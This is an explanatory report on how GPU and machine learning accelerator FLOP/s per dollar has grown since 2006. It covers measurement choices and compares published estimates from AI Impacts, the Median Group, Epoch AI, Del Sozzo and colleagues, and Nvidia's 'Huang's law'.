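# How fast computing power per dollar has improved in GPUs and machine learning accelerators since 2006

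## What FLOP per dollar measures

The price-performance of computer hardware is the amount of computing it provides for a given sum of money. For the chips that train and run neural networks, the usual measure is FLOP/s per dollar, which is the number of floating-point operations a chip can perform each second divided by its purchase price. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Most of the largest neural networks have run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose FLOP/s per dollar has doubled roughly every two to three years since 2006. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study of 470 GPU models by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, argues that this improvement allowed training runs to grow rapidly and so contributed to recent progress in AI.

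One GFLOP/s is a billion operations per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion. In many specification sheets, FLOPS means operations per second, but in other documents it means a number of operations. Writing the rate as FLOP/s avoids this ambiguity.

### What a GPU does

A GPU performs the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Chipmakers designed it for computer graphics, where every frame of a game requires similar arithmetic for millions of pixels. A computer's central processor (CPU) handles dozens to hundreds of threads, or separate streams of instructions, while a GPU handles tens to hundreds of thousands, according to *GPU Architecture*, a guide from Baseten, which sells AI computing services.

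Deep learning suits such a chip because it consists mostly of multiplying and adding. To compute each output, a neural network layer multiplies each number in its input by a stored weight and adds up the products, using a different set of weights for each output. When many inputs go through the layer together, this becomes a multiplication of two matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying a table of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns yields M × N results, each of which takes K multiplications and K additions, for a total of 2 × M × N × K FLOP, according to Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. Multiplying two square tables with 8,192 rows each therefore takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP. In training, each such layer needs three large matrix multiplications, one to compute its output and two to work out how its weights and inputs affected the error. *Training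 LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) reports that these layers account for over 90% of the FLOP in a language model with 30 billion weights.

An ordinary GPU core completes one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. A matrix unit is a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers in one step. Nvidia, the dominant GPU maker, introduced its version, the tensor core, in 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that a first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third on every tick, performing 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP. Matrix units now supply most of the arithmetic speed of data-center GPUs, which are sold for use in servers. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes the modern chip as little more than a set of cores specialized for matrix multiplication,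 attached to fast memory.

### Why the record starts in 2006

The earliest GPUs could only do graphics. The GeForce 256 of 1999 had fixed circuits for each stage of drawing a scene. Its successors gained programmable processors, one kind for the corners of shapes and another for pixels. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008), an account by Nvidia's own engineers, describes how the GeForce 8800 of November 2006 replaced both kinds with 128 identical processors, partly to keep one set from sitting idle while the other was busy. Because the new processors were general enough for both jobs, they could also do arithmetic unrelated to graphics.

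Nvidia supplied the software at the same time. In a press release of November 8, 2006, Nvidia (2006) unveiled CUDA, a system for writing GPU programs in the C language, and Nvidia (2007) released a public test version the following February. In June 2007 came the first Tesla products, which Ferguson (2007), in *Nvidia Tackles High-Performance Computing*, called the company's first attempt to bring its graphics technology into the data center. The single-card model, the Tesla C870, was largely a GeForce 8800 without video ports, at $1,499, as The Register's *Nvidia GPGPU line sparks into life with Tesla* (2007) pointed out. (Tesla was the name of the chip design as well as of the product line. Nvidia kept it for its computing cards until 2020.)

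This report starts in 2006 partly because Epoch AI's data excludes earlier cards. Epoch AI left them out because manufacturers had not published a theoretical speed for most of them, and because it doubted that GPUs from before general-purpose GPU computing were comparable with later ones.

### The speed

The numerator of the ratio is normally peak dense throughput, the maker's stated top speed when the chip processes every number it receives. Makers calculate this figure rather than measuring it, by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each performs per clock tick and the ticks per second. Nvidia gave the C870 a peak of 518 GFLOP/s. The GeForce 8800 GTX, its gaming counterpart, has 128 processors running at 1.35 billion ticks per second, according to a technical brief by Nvidia (2006). At two operations per tick, that gives 346 GFLOP/s. The chip also contains extra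 multipliers, meant for functions such as sines and square roots, which add one more operation per processor per tick and bring the total to 518. Excluding those extra operations lowers the figure for the C870, the first data-center card in the record, by a third, from 0.35 GFLOP/s per dollar to 0.23.

A peak speed means little without its number format, which is how the chip stores each number. FP64, FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are named for the number of bits they use, and BF16 is a second 16-bit format. Fewer bits mean lower precision. FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits, according to *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) by Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics. On matrix units, halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so one chip has several peak speeds. Comparing an old chip's FP32 speed with a new chip's FP8 speed therefore combines the speedup from using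 fewer bits with other hardware improvements. Our World in Data uses FP32 throughout to keep its series consistent, but notes that modern AI training typically uses faster, less precise formats.

Since 2020, specification sheets have often also listed a speed "with sparsity", which counts operations the chip skips as if it had performed them. The tensor core can skip these operations when at least two of every four neighboring numbers in a matrix are zero. Ordinary, or dense, matrices do not have this pattern, so the figure must be halved to compare it with a dense speed.

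Researchers use theoretical peak performance, even though it differs from performance in practice, because no other measure covers the whole period. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that no single benchmark or AI model has results for GPUs all the way from 2007 through 2025, while every card has a theoretical maximum.

### The price

The denominator is usually the launch price, which is the price the maker announced when the chip went on sale or, if that is unavailable, the earliest well-documented price. Launch prices are easy to find for gaming cards. The Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) lists the two GeForce 8800 cards at $599 and $449. They are harder to find for data-center chips, most of which have no official list price. In its work on AI chip sales, Epoch AI uses reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders to estimate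 what buyers were paying around the time each chip began shipping in volume. When it has only a price range, it takes the geometric mean, so $25,000 to $36,000 would become $30,000. The street price, which is what buyers pay later, can be quite different from the launch price.

The price covers the chip on its card or module, but not the rest of the server, electricity, cooling or the building.

General inflation also matters over almost two decades. Constant dollars express every price in the money of one base year, typically using the US consumer price index. This raises the prices of old chips, which lowers their FLOP/s per dollar and makes the growth since then look faster. In Epoch AI's series on chips sold from 2023 to 2025, FLOP/s per dollar grew 45% a year at original prices and 49% in constant dollars, a difference that reflects inflation of just under 3% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues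 use original prices, so their growth rates per dollar need adjusting before they can be compared with an inflation-adjusted series.

FLOP/s per dollar can grow at a very different rate from FLOP/s. Suppose that a chip with 100 TFLOP/s costs $10,000, and that its successor four years later has 400 TFLOP/s and costs $20,000, both in constant dollars. Speed has quadrupled, but FLOP/s per dollar has only doubled, from 10 GFLOP/s to 20 GFLOP/s. Someone who looked only at speed would overestimate by a factor of two, in doublings per year, how fast hardware was improving for a buyer with a fixed budget.

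### FLOP/s per dollar and total FLOP per dollar

FLOP/s per dollar is a rate. It describes how fast a dollar's worth of chip can calculate, and not how much calculation the dollar finally buys. For that, one also needs the chip's service life and its utilization, the share of peak speed that it achieves on average:

total FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s per dollar × service life in seconds × utilization

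The second chip in the example provides 20 GFLOP/s per dollar. Over four years, or about 126 million seconds, at 40% utilization, each dollar buys 2 × 10^10 × 1.26 × 10^8 × 0.4, or about 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then use up about $10 million worth of chips, excluding electricity and other costs.

The two quantities are easy to confuse, partly because "FLOP per dollar" can be shorthand for either. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI development used total FLOP per dollar, and Epoch AI warns that its own trend in FLOP/s per dollar is not quite comparable with hers.

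Utilization can be as low as 40% even when the work is nearly all multiplication, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports timings for one layer of BERT, a language model of the period, on Nvidia's V100 GPU. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. Steps with almost no arithmetic, such as rescaling numbers, took the other 39%, during which the chip mostly waited for data to arrive from memory. The paper also cites a well-tuned training system that reached only about 30% of peak.

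Memory bandwidth can limit even matrix multiplication. Nvidia calculates that a V100 must perform about 139 operations for every byte it fetches from memory to keep its tensor cores busy. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows involves 2,730 operations per byte. If one of the matrices has only 128 columns, the figure drops to 124, and memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Total FLOP per dollar grows at the same rate as FLOP/s per dollar if service life and utilization stay the same from one generation to the next, but they may not. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reach the processor, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, which makes it harder for software to keep newer chips busy. For large clusters, the only way to know whether utilization has changed is to measure it. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training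 Benchmarks*, report utilization and total cost of ownership from runs on more than 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year traces an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. Estimates of progress rest on this fact. The researcher plots each chip as a point, with its release date t along the bottom and the natural logarithm of its FLOP/s per dollar, P, up the side, and then fits a straight line:

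ln P = a + βt

Least squares, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope β gives the annual growth rate g, because g = e^β − 1. The doubling time T follows from asking how long the line takes to rise by ln 2:

T = ln 2 / β = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

With the two invented chips, the line joins two points. FLOP/s per dollar doubles in four years, so β is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173, and growth is 19% a year. Speed alone doubles in two years, so its β is twice as large and its growth is 41% a year.

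A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, since 2 raised to the power 3.3 is about 10. The most common conversions are these:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 6.8 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

Some authors state the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year instead. Dividing 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, by that slope gives the doubling time, so 0.12 orders of magnitude per year means a doubling every 2.5 years.

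A half-year difference in doubling time has a large effect over 18 years. Growth of 30% a year multiplies FLOP/s per dollar by about 110 over that period, and growth of 40% a year multiplies it by about 430.

The slope also depends on which chips go into the fit and how much each one counts. An ordinary regression treats each chip model as one point, regardless of sales. Epoch AI's sales-based series gives popular chips more weight by dividing the combined speed of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. This measures how much speed the average dollar bought, so it can rise when buyers switch to a better-value chip that was already on sale.

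## Estimates published from 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, three research groups published estimates of how fast GPU FLOP/s per dollar was growing. Even for FP32 speeds alone, their doubling times ranged from 1.5 years, which implies a hundredfold gain over a decade, to about five years, which implies a fourfold gain. Much of the disagreement comes from the groups' different choices of chips, start dates, prices and ways of fitting a line.

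### AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied computing prices because forecasters used them to predict when hardware for advanced AI would become affordable. It estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown tenfold about every four years for the past quarter century. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, written in late 2017, concluded that growth had slowed, with the best FP32 performance per dollar on the market improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five years.

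AI Impacts read this range off a chart of launch prices and peak speeds, which it had collected mainly from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. As a check, it retrieved old copies of a list of the 50 best-value GPUs from Passmark, which publishes benchmark results and prices for computer parts. It followed the card at the 95th percentile, because the highest values appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors. Performance per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years. Passmark measures performance by running tests, so the agreement suggests that makers' theoretical speeds had not badly distorted the trend. The data were still rough, and AI Impacts had left out many chips for lack of a price. It also warned that it had looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining mistakes probably biased the results toward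 what seemed believable.

AI Impacts published a larger study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, in 2020, with Asya Bergal as primary author. It tracked the price of one FLOP/s, the inverse of FLOP/s per dollar, so progress appears as a falling price. A 13% annual fall in that price equals a 15% annual rise in FLOP/s per dollar. Like the 2017 work, the study followed the cheapest computing available rather than the average card.

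Bergal used launch prices and retail prices over time, both in 2019 dollars. The launch prices were for cards released from late 2007 to January 2020. The retail prices, which allow an old card to become the best value after a price cut, were 38,138 Passmark prices for 352 GPUs, dating from 2011 to early 2020. In every ten-day period (30 days for FP16), she discarded the cheapest 5% of offers, to exclude brief discounts on a few cards, and used the cheapest that remained. The table gives the number of years each price would take to fall tenfold, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

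| Operation | Launch prices | Retail prices | Doubling time at retail prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 (16.3–18.1) | 5.1 years |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 (8.8–11) | 3.0 years |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 (4–5.2) | 1.4 years |

A fused multiply-add is a multiplication and an addition performed as one instruction. Tensor cores perform only this kind of operation, so their speed counts in the last row and not in the other two. (Epoch AI's later summary of earlier research lists Bergal's FP32 result as a doubling time of 4.4 years, but a tenfold fall in 17 years works out at 5.1.)

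Measured FP32 progress was slow partly because chipmakers used some of each new chip for FP16 circuits and, later, tensor cores, whose operations an FP32 measure does not include. Three people, including an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts that transistors used for one kind of arithmetic are not available for another. The shift toward FP16 also inflated the FP16 results. AI Impacts suggested that FP16 might have been "catching up" as it received more of the chip, in which case its rapid growth could not last.

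At launch prices, the cheapest FP32 computing reached $0.03 per GFLOP/s in 2017 and was no cheaper when the study ended in early 2020. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone who could find a better value, and nobody claimed it. Cryptocurrency miners had pushed up retail prices in 2017, but this made little difference to the trend. Using only data up to the end of 2016 still gives a tenfold fall in 16 years.

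The price of computing fell more slowly in the retail series than in the launch series, partly because the retail series started from a lower price. In March 2011 the best value at retail was the Radeon HD 5850, an AMD card that had launched at $259 and was by then selling for $185. The cheapest FP32 computing already cost about a quarter less at retail than at launch prices. At launch prices, the cost of computing fell from 2011 onward at a rate of tenfold every 13.5 years. If the two series had met by 2020, the lower starting price alone would lengthen the time for a tenfold fall at retail to about 17 years.

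The evidence for the fused multiply-add result is much weaker. It covers only about five years, and in that time the first cards with tensor cores improved the best value roughly threefold in one step. Epoch AI later objected that a line through successive best values rested on only nine data points.

### The Median Group

In 2018 the Median Group, another research organization, estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years from data on 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. It used FP32 speeds, so neither lower precision nor tensor cores can explain why its doubling time was less than a third of Bergal's.

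The early cards in the Median Group's data are a more likely cause. The group included the pre-2006 GPUs that Epoch AI excluded because their speeds were doubtful. Gains were also especially fast from 2007 to 2012. In a discussion of the estimate on the forum LessWrong, *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance*, one reader attributed this to the shift from graphics hardware to general-purpose computing that began with CUDA. A trend line that includes this period is steeper than one that starts in 2011, as Bergal's retail series does.

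The Median Group also used an unusual weighting to fit its line. One member explained in the discussion that they had plotted the data on a logarithmic scale but weighted each chip by the square root of its FLOP/s per dollar, because the points did not lie on a straight line. A chip with 100 times the FLOP/s per dollar of another therefore counted ten times as much, which favored newer and better chips. This weighting probably did not produce the high growth rate, because if growth was slowing, as some readers suspected, extra weight on the newest chips would have flattened the line.

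Epoch AI later told the Median Group about problems it had found in the group's estimate, and the group corrected them. Because of those problems and the doubtful early speeds, 1.5 years is the least reliable FP32 figure of the period.

### Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs

Epoch AI's 2022 study, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, covered many more chips. Its prices came from two existing datasets, the Median Group's and one by Sun and colleagues with 413 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Sun and colleagues had collected data on more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs for *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019). Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged the two datasets and removed duplicates, cards from before 2006 and versions of a product with essentially the same specifications, such as Nvidia's Tesla K40c and K40d. This left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

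Many GPUs have a known speed but no known price, and leaving them out could have skewed the result. To check, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted the growth in speed for all 1,848 GPUs with speed data and found almost the same trend as among the 470 with known prices, although the priced cards tended to be faster. The test used only speed data, so the missing prices may still have followed a different trend.

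They then fitted a trend line to the whole dataset and to several parts of it. The table gives the doubling times in years, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| GPUs | Number | FLOP/s per dollar | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 (2.14–2.51) |
| Used in machine learning research, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 (1.69–2.43) |
| Best in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 (2.40–3.30) |
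| With known FP16 speed, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 2.91 (1.94–5.83) |

A doubling time of 2.46 years is growth of 33% a year, or about 68-fold over 15 years. The two columns of doubling times also show how prices changed. FLOP/s per dollar is FLOP/s divided by price, so the logarithmic growth rate of the price is that of FLOP/s minus that of FLOP/s per dollar. For the 470 GPUs, the typical price of a new card rose by just under 2% a year, which is why speed and speed per dollar grew at nearly the same rate.

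The confidence interval for all GPUs is narrow, even though cards released at the same time can differ more than tenfold in FLOP/s per dollar. A LessWrong commenter asked whether such scattered data justified three significant figures. With 470 points, regression can locate the slope precisely even when most cards lie far from the line. But the interval accounts only for random scatter, not for errors in the prices or for the many cards that share a design and so are not independent observations. It also depends on the trend being straight. The same commenter thought that the points before 2008 followed a different pattern and judged by eye that the later ones showed a doubling time of more than four years, which would be close to the AI Impacts results.

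#### Why the best chips improved more slowly

For the third row of the table, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu selected the GPU with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in each month. The best value doubled every 2.95 years, so it rose about 34-fold in 15 years, half as much as the average. This is possible if the average card started far behind the best one and narrowed the gap. For example, if the best card of 2006 offered six times the FLOP/s per dollar of the average card, then at these growth rates the best card of 2021 would offer three times as much as the average card.

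Such a difference cannot last forever, since the average can never exceed the best. Eventually the best cards must improve faster or the average must improve more slowly, which matters when extrapolating the 2.46-year trend. Epoch AI called the difference statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The two confidence intervals overlap, and if the two groups of cards were independent samples, their slopes would differ by about two standard errors, which is right at the usual threshold for significance. The groups are not independent, because the 57 best cards are among the 470.

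Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, among Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025, FLOP/s per dollar grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly for the fastest GPU of each year than for the whole range. The fastest chips' FP16 speed grew 69% a year, compared with 62% for the whole range, but their launch prices also rose faster, by 23% a year compared with 15%.

#### How far to trust the machine learning sample

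The doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning seems the most relevant to AI, but it rests on only 26 GPU models. Epoch AI had earlier examined 75 papers that introduced milestone machine learning systems and identified 42 GPU models used to train them, of which 26 were in the price dataset.

The confidence interval for the 26 machine learning GPUs runs from 25% to 57% growth a year. This includes the 33% for all 470 GPUs, so the data cannot show that machine learning GPUs improved faster. The interval for the slope is 4.3 times as wide as the one for all 470. That is close to the 4.25 expected from the smaller sample, because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of points, and the square root of 470/26 is 4.25.

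The choice of chips may also have made improvement look faster than it was. The older GPUs in the sample offered middling value for their time, while the newest were among the best. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suggested that laboratories had begun to spend more on top GPUs. If so, the trend line would be steeper even if the chips on sale had improved no faster than before. They considered a doubling time of two years too optimistic, recommended about 2.5 years, and judged anything below two or above three implausible.

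#### The choice of FP32

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu based these conclusions on FP32 because they had far more data for it and the FP16 trend did not differ significantly. But the FP16 interval, from 21% to 51% growth a year, is too wide to establish whether the two trends differ. They had also discarded the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs as probable errors because those speeds were about one-sixtieth of the same cards' FP32 speeds.

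Epoch AI's study emphasized FP32, but one of its authors later changed his mind. In a comment on the LessWrong version, he wrote that FP32 was "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML" because it leaves out tensor cores and lower-precision formats. The study had led him to believe that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, but he now thought effective growth was probably faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

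### Huang's law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described a much faster rate of progress. In a 2018 keynote, which The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* quotes, Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had accelerated simulations of molecules 25 times in five years, compared with ten times for Moore's law. The journalist Tekla Perry named this "Huang's law" in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 1.08 years. (Huang's version of Moore's law was itself a fast one, since doubling every two years gives a factor of 5.7 in five years, not ten.)

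The original claim was about how quickly a whole system finishes a job. Perry reports in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* that Huang wanted to count advances in chip design, connections between chips, memory and algorithms as well as circuits. Nvidia similarly credited system software and optimized applications. Some of those software improvements might have made older GPUs faster too. A 25-fold speedup of a simulation therefore does not imply that peak FLOP/s rose 25-fold.

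Later versions focused on AI and single chips. In 2020, the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims reported that, by Nvidia's figures, performance on one class of AI calculations had risen 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, doubling every 11 months. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a later post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reported that the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, divided a thousandfold gain over about a decade into four factors: 16 from simpler number formats, 12.5 from instructions that do more work at once, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from skipping zeros.

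Joel Hruska argued in ExtremeTech in 2020 that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's law, and that AI chips were improving quickly only because their makers were still using up the easy gains. The Chip Letter examines both objections. The first looks overstated, since manufacturing contributed only a factor of 2.5 to the thousandfold gain in Dally's breakdown. The second is stronger, because number formats can shrink from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, but not indefinitely.

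Del Sozzo and colleagues reject Huang's law as a measure of progress for the same reason. The version Nvidia presented in 2024 runs from the P100 (2016, 19 TFLOP/s in FP16) to the B200 (2024, 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity), a doubling every 0.8 years based on only five chips. Halving the B200 figure to remove the effect of sparsity and dividing it by four to convert from FP4 to FP16 leaves about 2,500 TFLOP/s. This reduces the gain to about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years. For Nvidia's data-center GPUs as a whole, the FP16 doubling time was 1.43 years.

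Nvidia's data-center chips have sped up faster than Moore's law, as Huang's law claims, but not as fast as its headline rates. Huang's law does not hold for GPUs in general at a fixed precision. Among the 470 GPUs in the 2022 study, FP32 speed doubled every 2.31 years, slightly slower than Moore's law.

None of these versions includes price. Leaving it out makes little difference for the cards in Epoch AI's study, whose typical price hardly rose, but a large difference for Nvidia's data-center GPUs, whose launch prices rose 15% a year before adjusting for inflation. The FP16 speed per dollar of these GPUs grew 41% a year, doubling about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 but costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so its performance per dollar is only about 37 times as high.

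## Estimates published since 2023 and why they differ

Studies published since 2023 estimate that FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 1.3 to about 3 years. Several use data that Epoch AI collected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Number format causes the largest differences. For the same data-center GPUs at the same prices, the doubling time is 1.9 years in FP16 but 1.3 years in the lowest precision each chip supports.

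### The 2023 study of machine learning chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, examined two samples. The first was 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers commonly used in notable machine learning experiments. Besides GPUs, it included tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google developed for neural networks. The second was 1,948 GPUs of all kinds released from 2006 to 2021, taken from the dataset by Sun and colleagues that also supplied many of the prices for Epoch AI's 2022 study.

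FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years in both samples. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (39% growth a year) among the 33 machine learning chips with price data, and every 2.5 years (32% a year) among the general GPUs. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos used bootstrapping to calculate intervals for the machine learning chips. They refitted the line to 1,000 random samples drawn from the original chips, allowing repeats. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.1 to 2.6 years for speed and from 1.6 to 2.9 years for speed per dollar.

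The 2022 study found almost the same doubling times, 2.07 years for machine learning GPUs and 2.46 for all GPUs. The agreement for all GPUs does little to confirm the estimate, because the two studies shared a source. The machine learning sample grew from 26 to 33 priced chips and extended to 2023, but the interval for its growth rate, 27% to 54% a year, was still too wide to detect a moderate change.

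The study spread each chip's inflation-adjusted price over an assumed two-year life, which gives total FLOP per dollar but does not change the growth rate. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card scored highest on this measure, at about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, or 67 GFLOP/s per dollar. TPUs had no purchase price, so the study estimated one from Google Cloud's rental prices on July 3, 2023, assuming a 40% profit margin. The estimates for older TPUs therefore reflect 2023 rental prices, which may have been lower than when the chips were new.

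The Radeon's lead held only in FP32. On 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performed about ten times as many operations per dollar.

### Epoch AI's database and its current trend

Epoch AI later opened a public database of machine learning hardware. It covered over 100 accelerators at launch, by Epoch AI's count, and over 180 by November 19, 2026, the latest update listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The database includes a chip if developers trained a notable AI model on it, a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or its maker clearly built it for machine learning. Epoch AI takes launch prices from sources such as news coverage and price archives, but many entries are incomplete. Our World in Data publishes a version of Epoch AI's price data in 2024 dollars, so its figures are not a separate estimate.

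*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, October 2024) compared leading data-center GPUs and reported that their performance per dollar doubled every 2.6 years. Epoch AI calculated the price of each GPU by dividing the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia DGX server by eight, so it included a share of the server and its internal connections. Epoch AI adjusted prices for inflation using a producer price index.

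Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, now gives a faster rate of 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The rate comes from the sales-based series, which covers the 24 chips for which Epoch AI has both a price and sales estimates, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years.

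Epoch AI changed almost every part of its method between the 30% and 49% estimates, so the increase does not mean that progress accelerated. It replaced a comparison of leading GPUs with an average over all chips sold, including Google's and Amazon's own. Those two companies do not pay a chip designer's profit margin, so their chips are counted at a lower price than an outside buyer would probably pay. The new series also leaves out the cost of the server and adjusts for inflation with the consumer price index.

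Epoch AI's new series also uses an unusual measure of speed, which multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gets the same score in both formats, so lower precision usually doesn't raise the score.

The GB300, Nvidia's newest chip in the series, is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its GPU, the B300, at 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 14,000 in FP4, so halving the number of bits roughly triples the speed. When speed is multiplied by the number of bits, the B300's result is about 118 times that of Nvidia's 2016 P100 in FP8 and about 184 times in FP4. Epoch AI's factor of roughly 200 fits only the FP4 speed. The GB300 made up more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, and counting it at its FP8 speed would lower the growth rate for the whole series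 from 49% to about 40% a year.

### Other estimates from 2025 and 2026

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68 of them. Speed per dollar grew 31% a year for FP32 and 41% for FP16. Counting the operations that chips skip in sparse matrices would raise these rates to 40% and 50%. Buyers often negotiate bulk deals, so launch prices only partly reflect what they pay.

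Del Sozzo and colleagues set their results beside those of Epoch AI's database:

| Growth per year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 36% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 28% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their estimates differ from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's data covered 170 devices from many makers, while theirs covers only the Nvidia line that most AI developers use. Epoch AI also fitted separate trends for ordinary cores and tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined them into one series because the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the chip, and they used the tensor core speed as soon as it became available.

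A rough calculation suggests that the second reason could account for most of the difference in FP16 speed. FP16 circuits, introduced in 2016, and tensor cores, introduced in 2017, together raised FP16 speed about tenfold. If chips are spread evenly over 18 years, a tenfold jump in the middle adds 1.5 × ln 10 / 18, or 0.19, to the slope of a least-squares line. Subtracting this from the combined slope of 0.48 leaves 0.29, or 34% a year, close to Epoch AI's 36%. The combined series better describes the gains for buyers of matrix arithmetic, but separate series are safer for extrapolation because the switch to tensor cores happens only once.

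The near-identical rates for FP32 speed per dollar are largely a coincidence. Del Sozzo and colleagues counted TF32, a 19-bit tensor core format, as FP32. This helped raise their estimate of FP32 speed growth to 51% a year, but launch prices of the data-center GPUs rose 15% a year, which offset much of the gain.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits price trends to the data-center GPUs in Epoch AI's database to work out when regenerating an AI image would become cheaper than storing it. The price of one TFLOP/s fell 30% a year in FP16 and 41% a year in the lowest precision that each chip's tensor cores supported. These rates equal growth of 43% and 69% a year in FLOP/s per dollar.

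Baily and colleagues studied GPUs of every class, from laptops to data centers, but their reported figures imply two different growth rates. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily's team reported that the price per TFLOP/s fell about 24% a year, which would mean that FLOP/s per dollar grew 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. But Baily's team also reported that speed rose 23% a year and price fell 1%, which together imply growth of only 24% a year, or a doubling every 3.2 years. Their data mostly excluded tensor cores.

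Economists use hedonic price indexes, which are more refined than a simple ratio. These estimate how much each feature of a product adds to its price, then track what a product of constant quality would cost. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a quality-adjusted index for AI services, cites hedonic work on microprocessors and cloud computing, including models from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. No comparable official index seems to exist for GPUs. One would probably show slower progress than FLOP/s per dollar does, because it would also give weight to memory, and the 2023 study found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of machine learning chips doubled only about every four years.

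The work on microprocessors also showed that an official index that tracked the list prices of existing models understated how much prices fell once those list prices stopped changing. Epoch AI's sales-based series may have a similar flaw, because it holds every chip at one price throughout except Nvidia's H100, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

### The estimates compared

The table lists the main estimates from both periods. Doubling times are in years. A dash means that the detail is unclear.

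| Study | Chips | Period | Format | Prices | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best value | To 2017 | FP32 | Launch | 3–5 |
| Median Group, 2018 | 223 GPUs | To 2018 | FP32 | – | 1.5 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value | 2007–2020 | FP32 | Launch, 2019 dollars | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value | 2011–2020 | FP32 | Retail, 2019 dollars | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value | To 2020 | FP16 | Retail, 2019 dollars | 3.0 |
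| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best value | Five years to 2020 | FP16 fused multiply-add | Retail, 2019 dollars | 1.4 |
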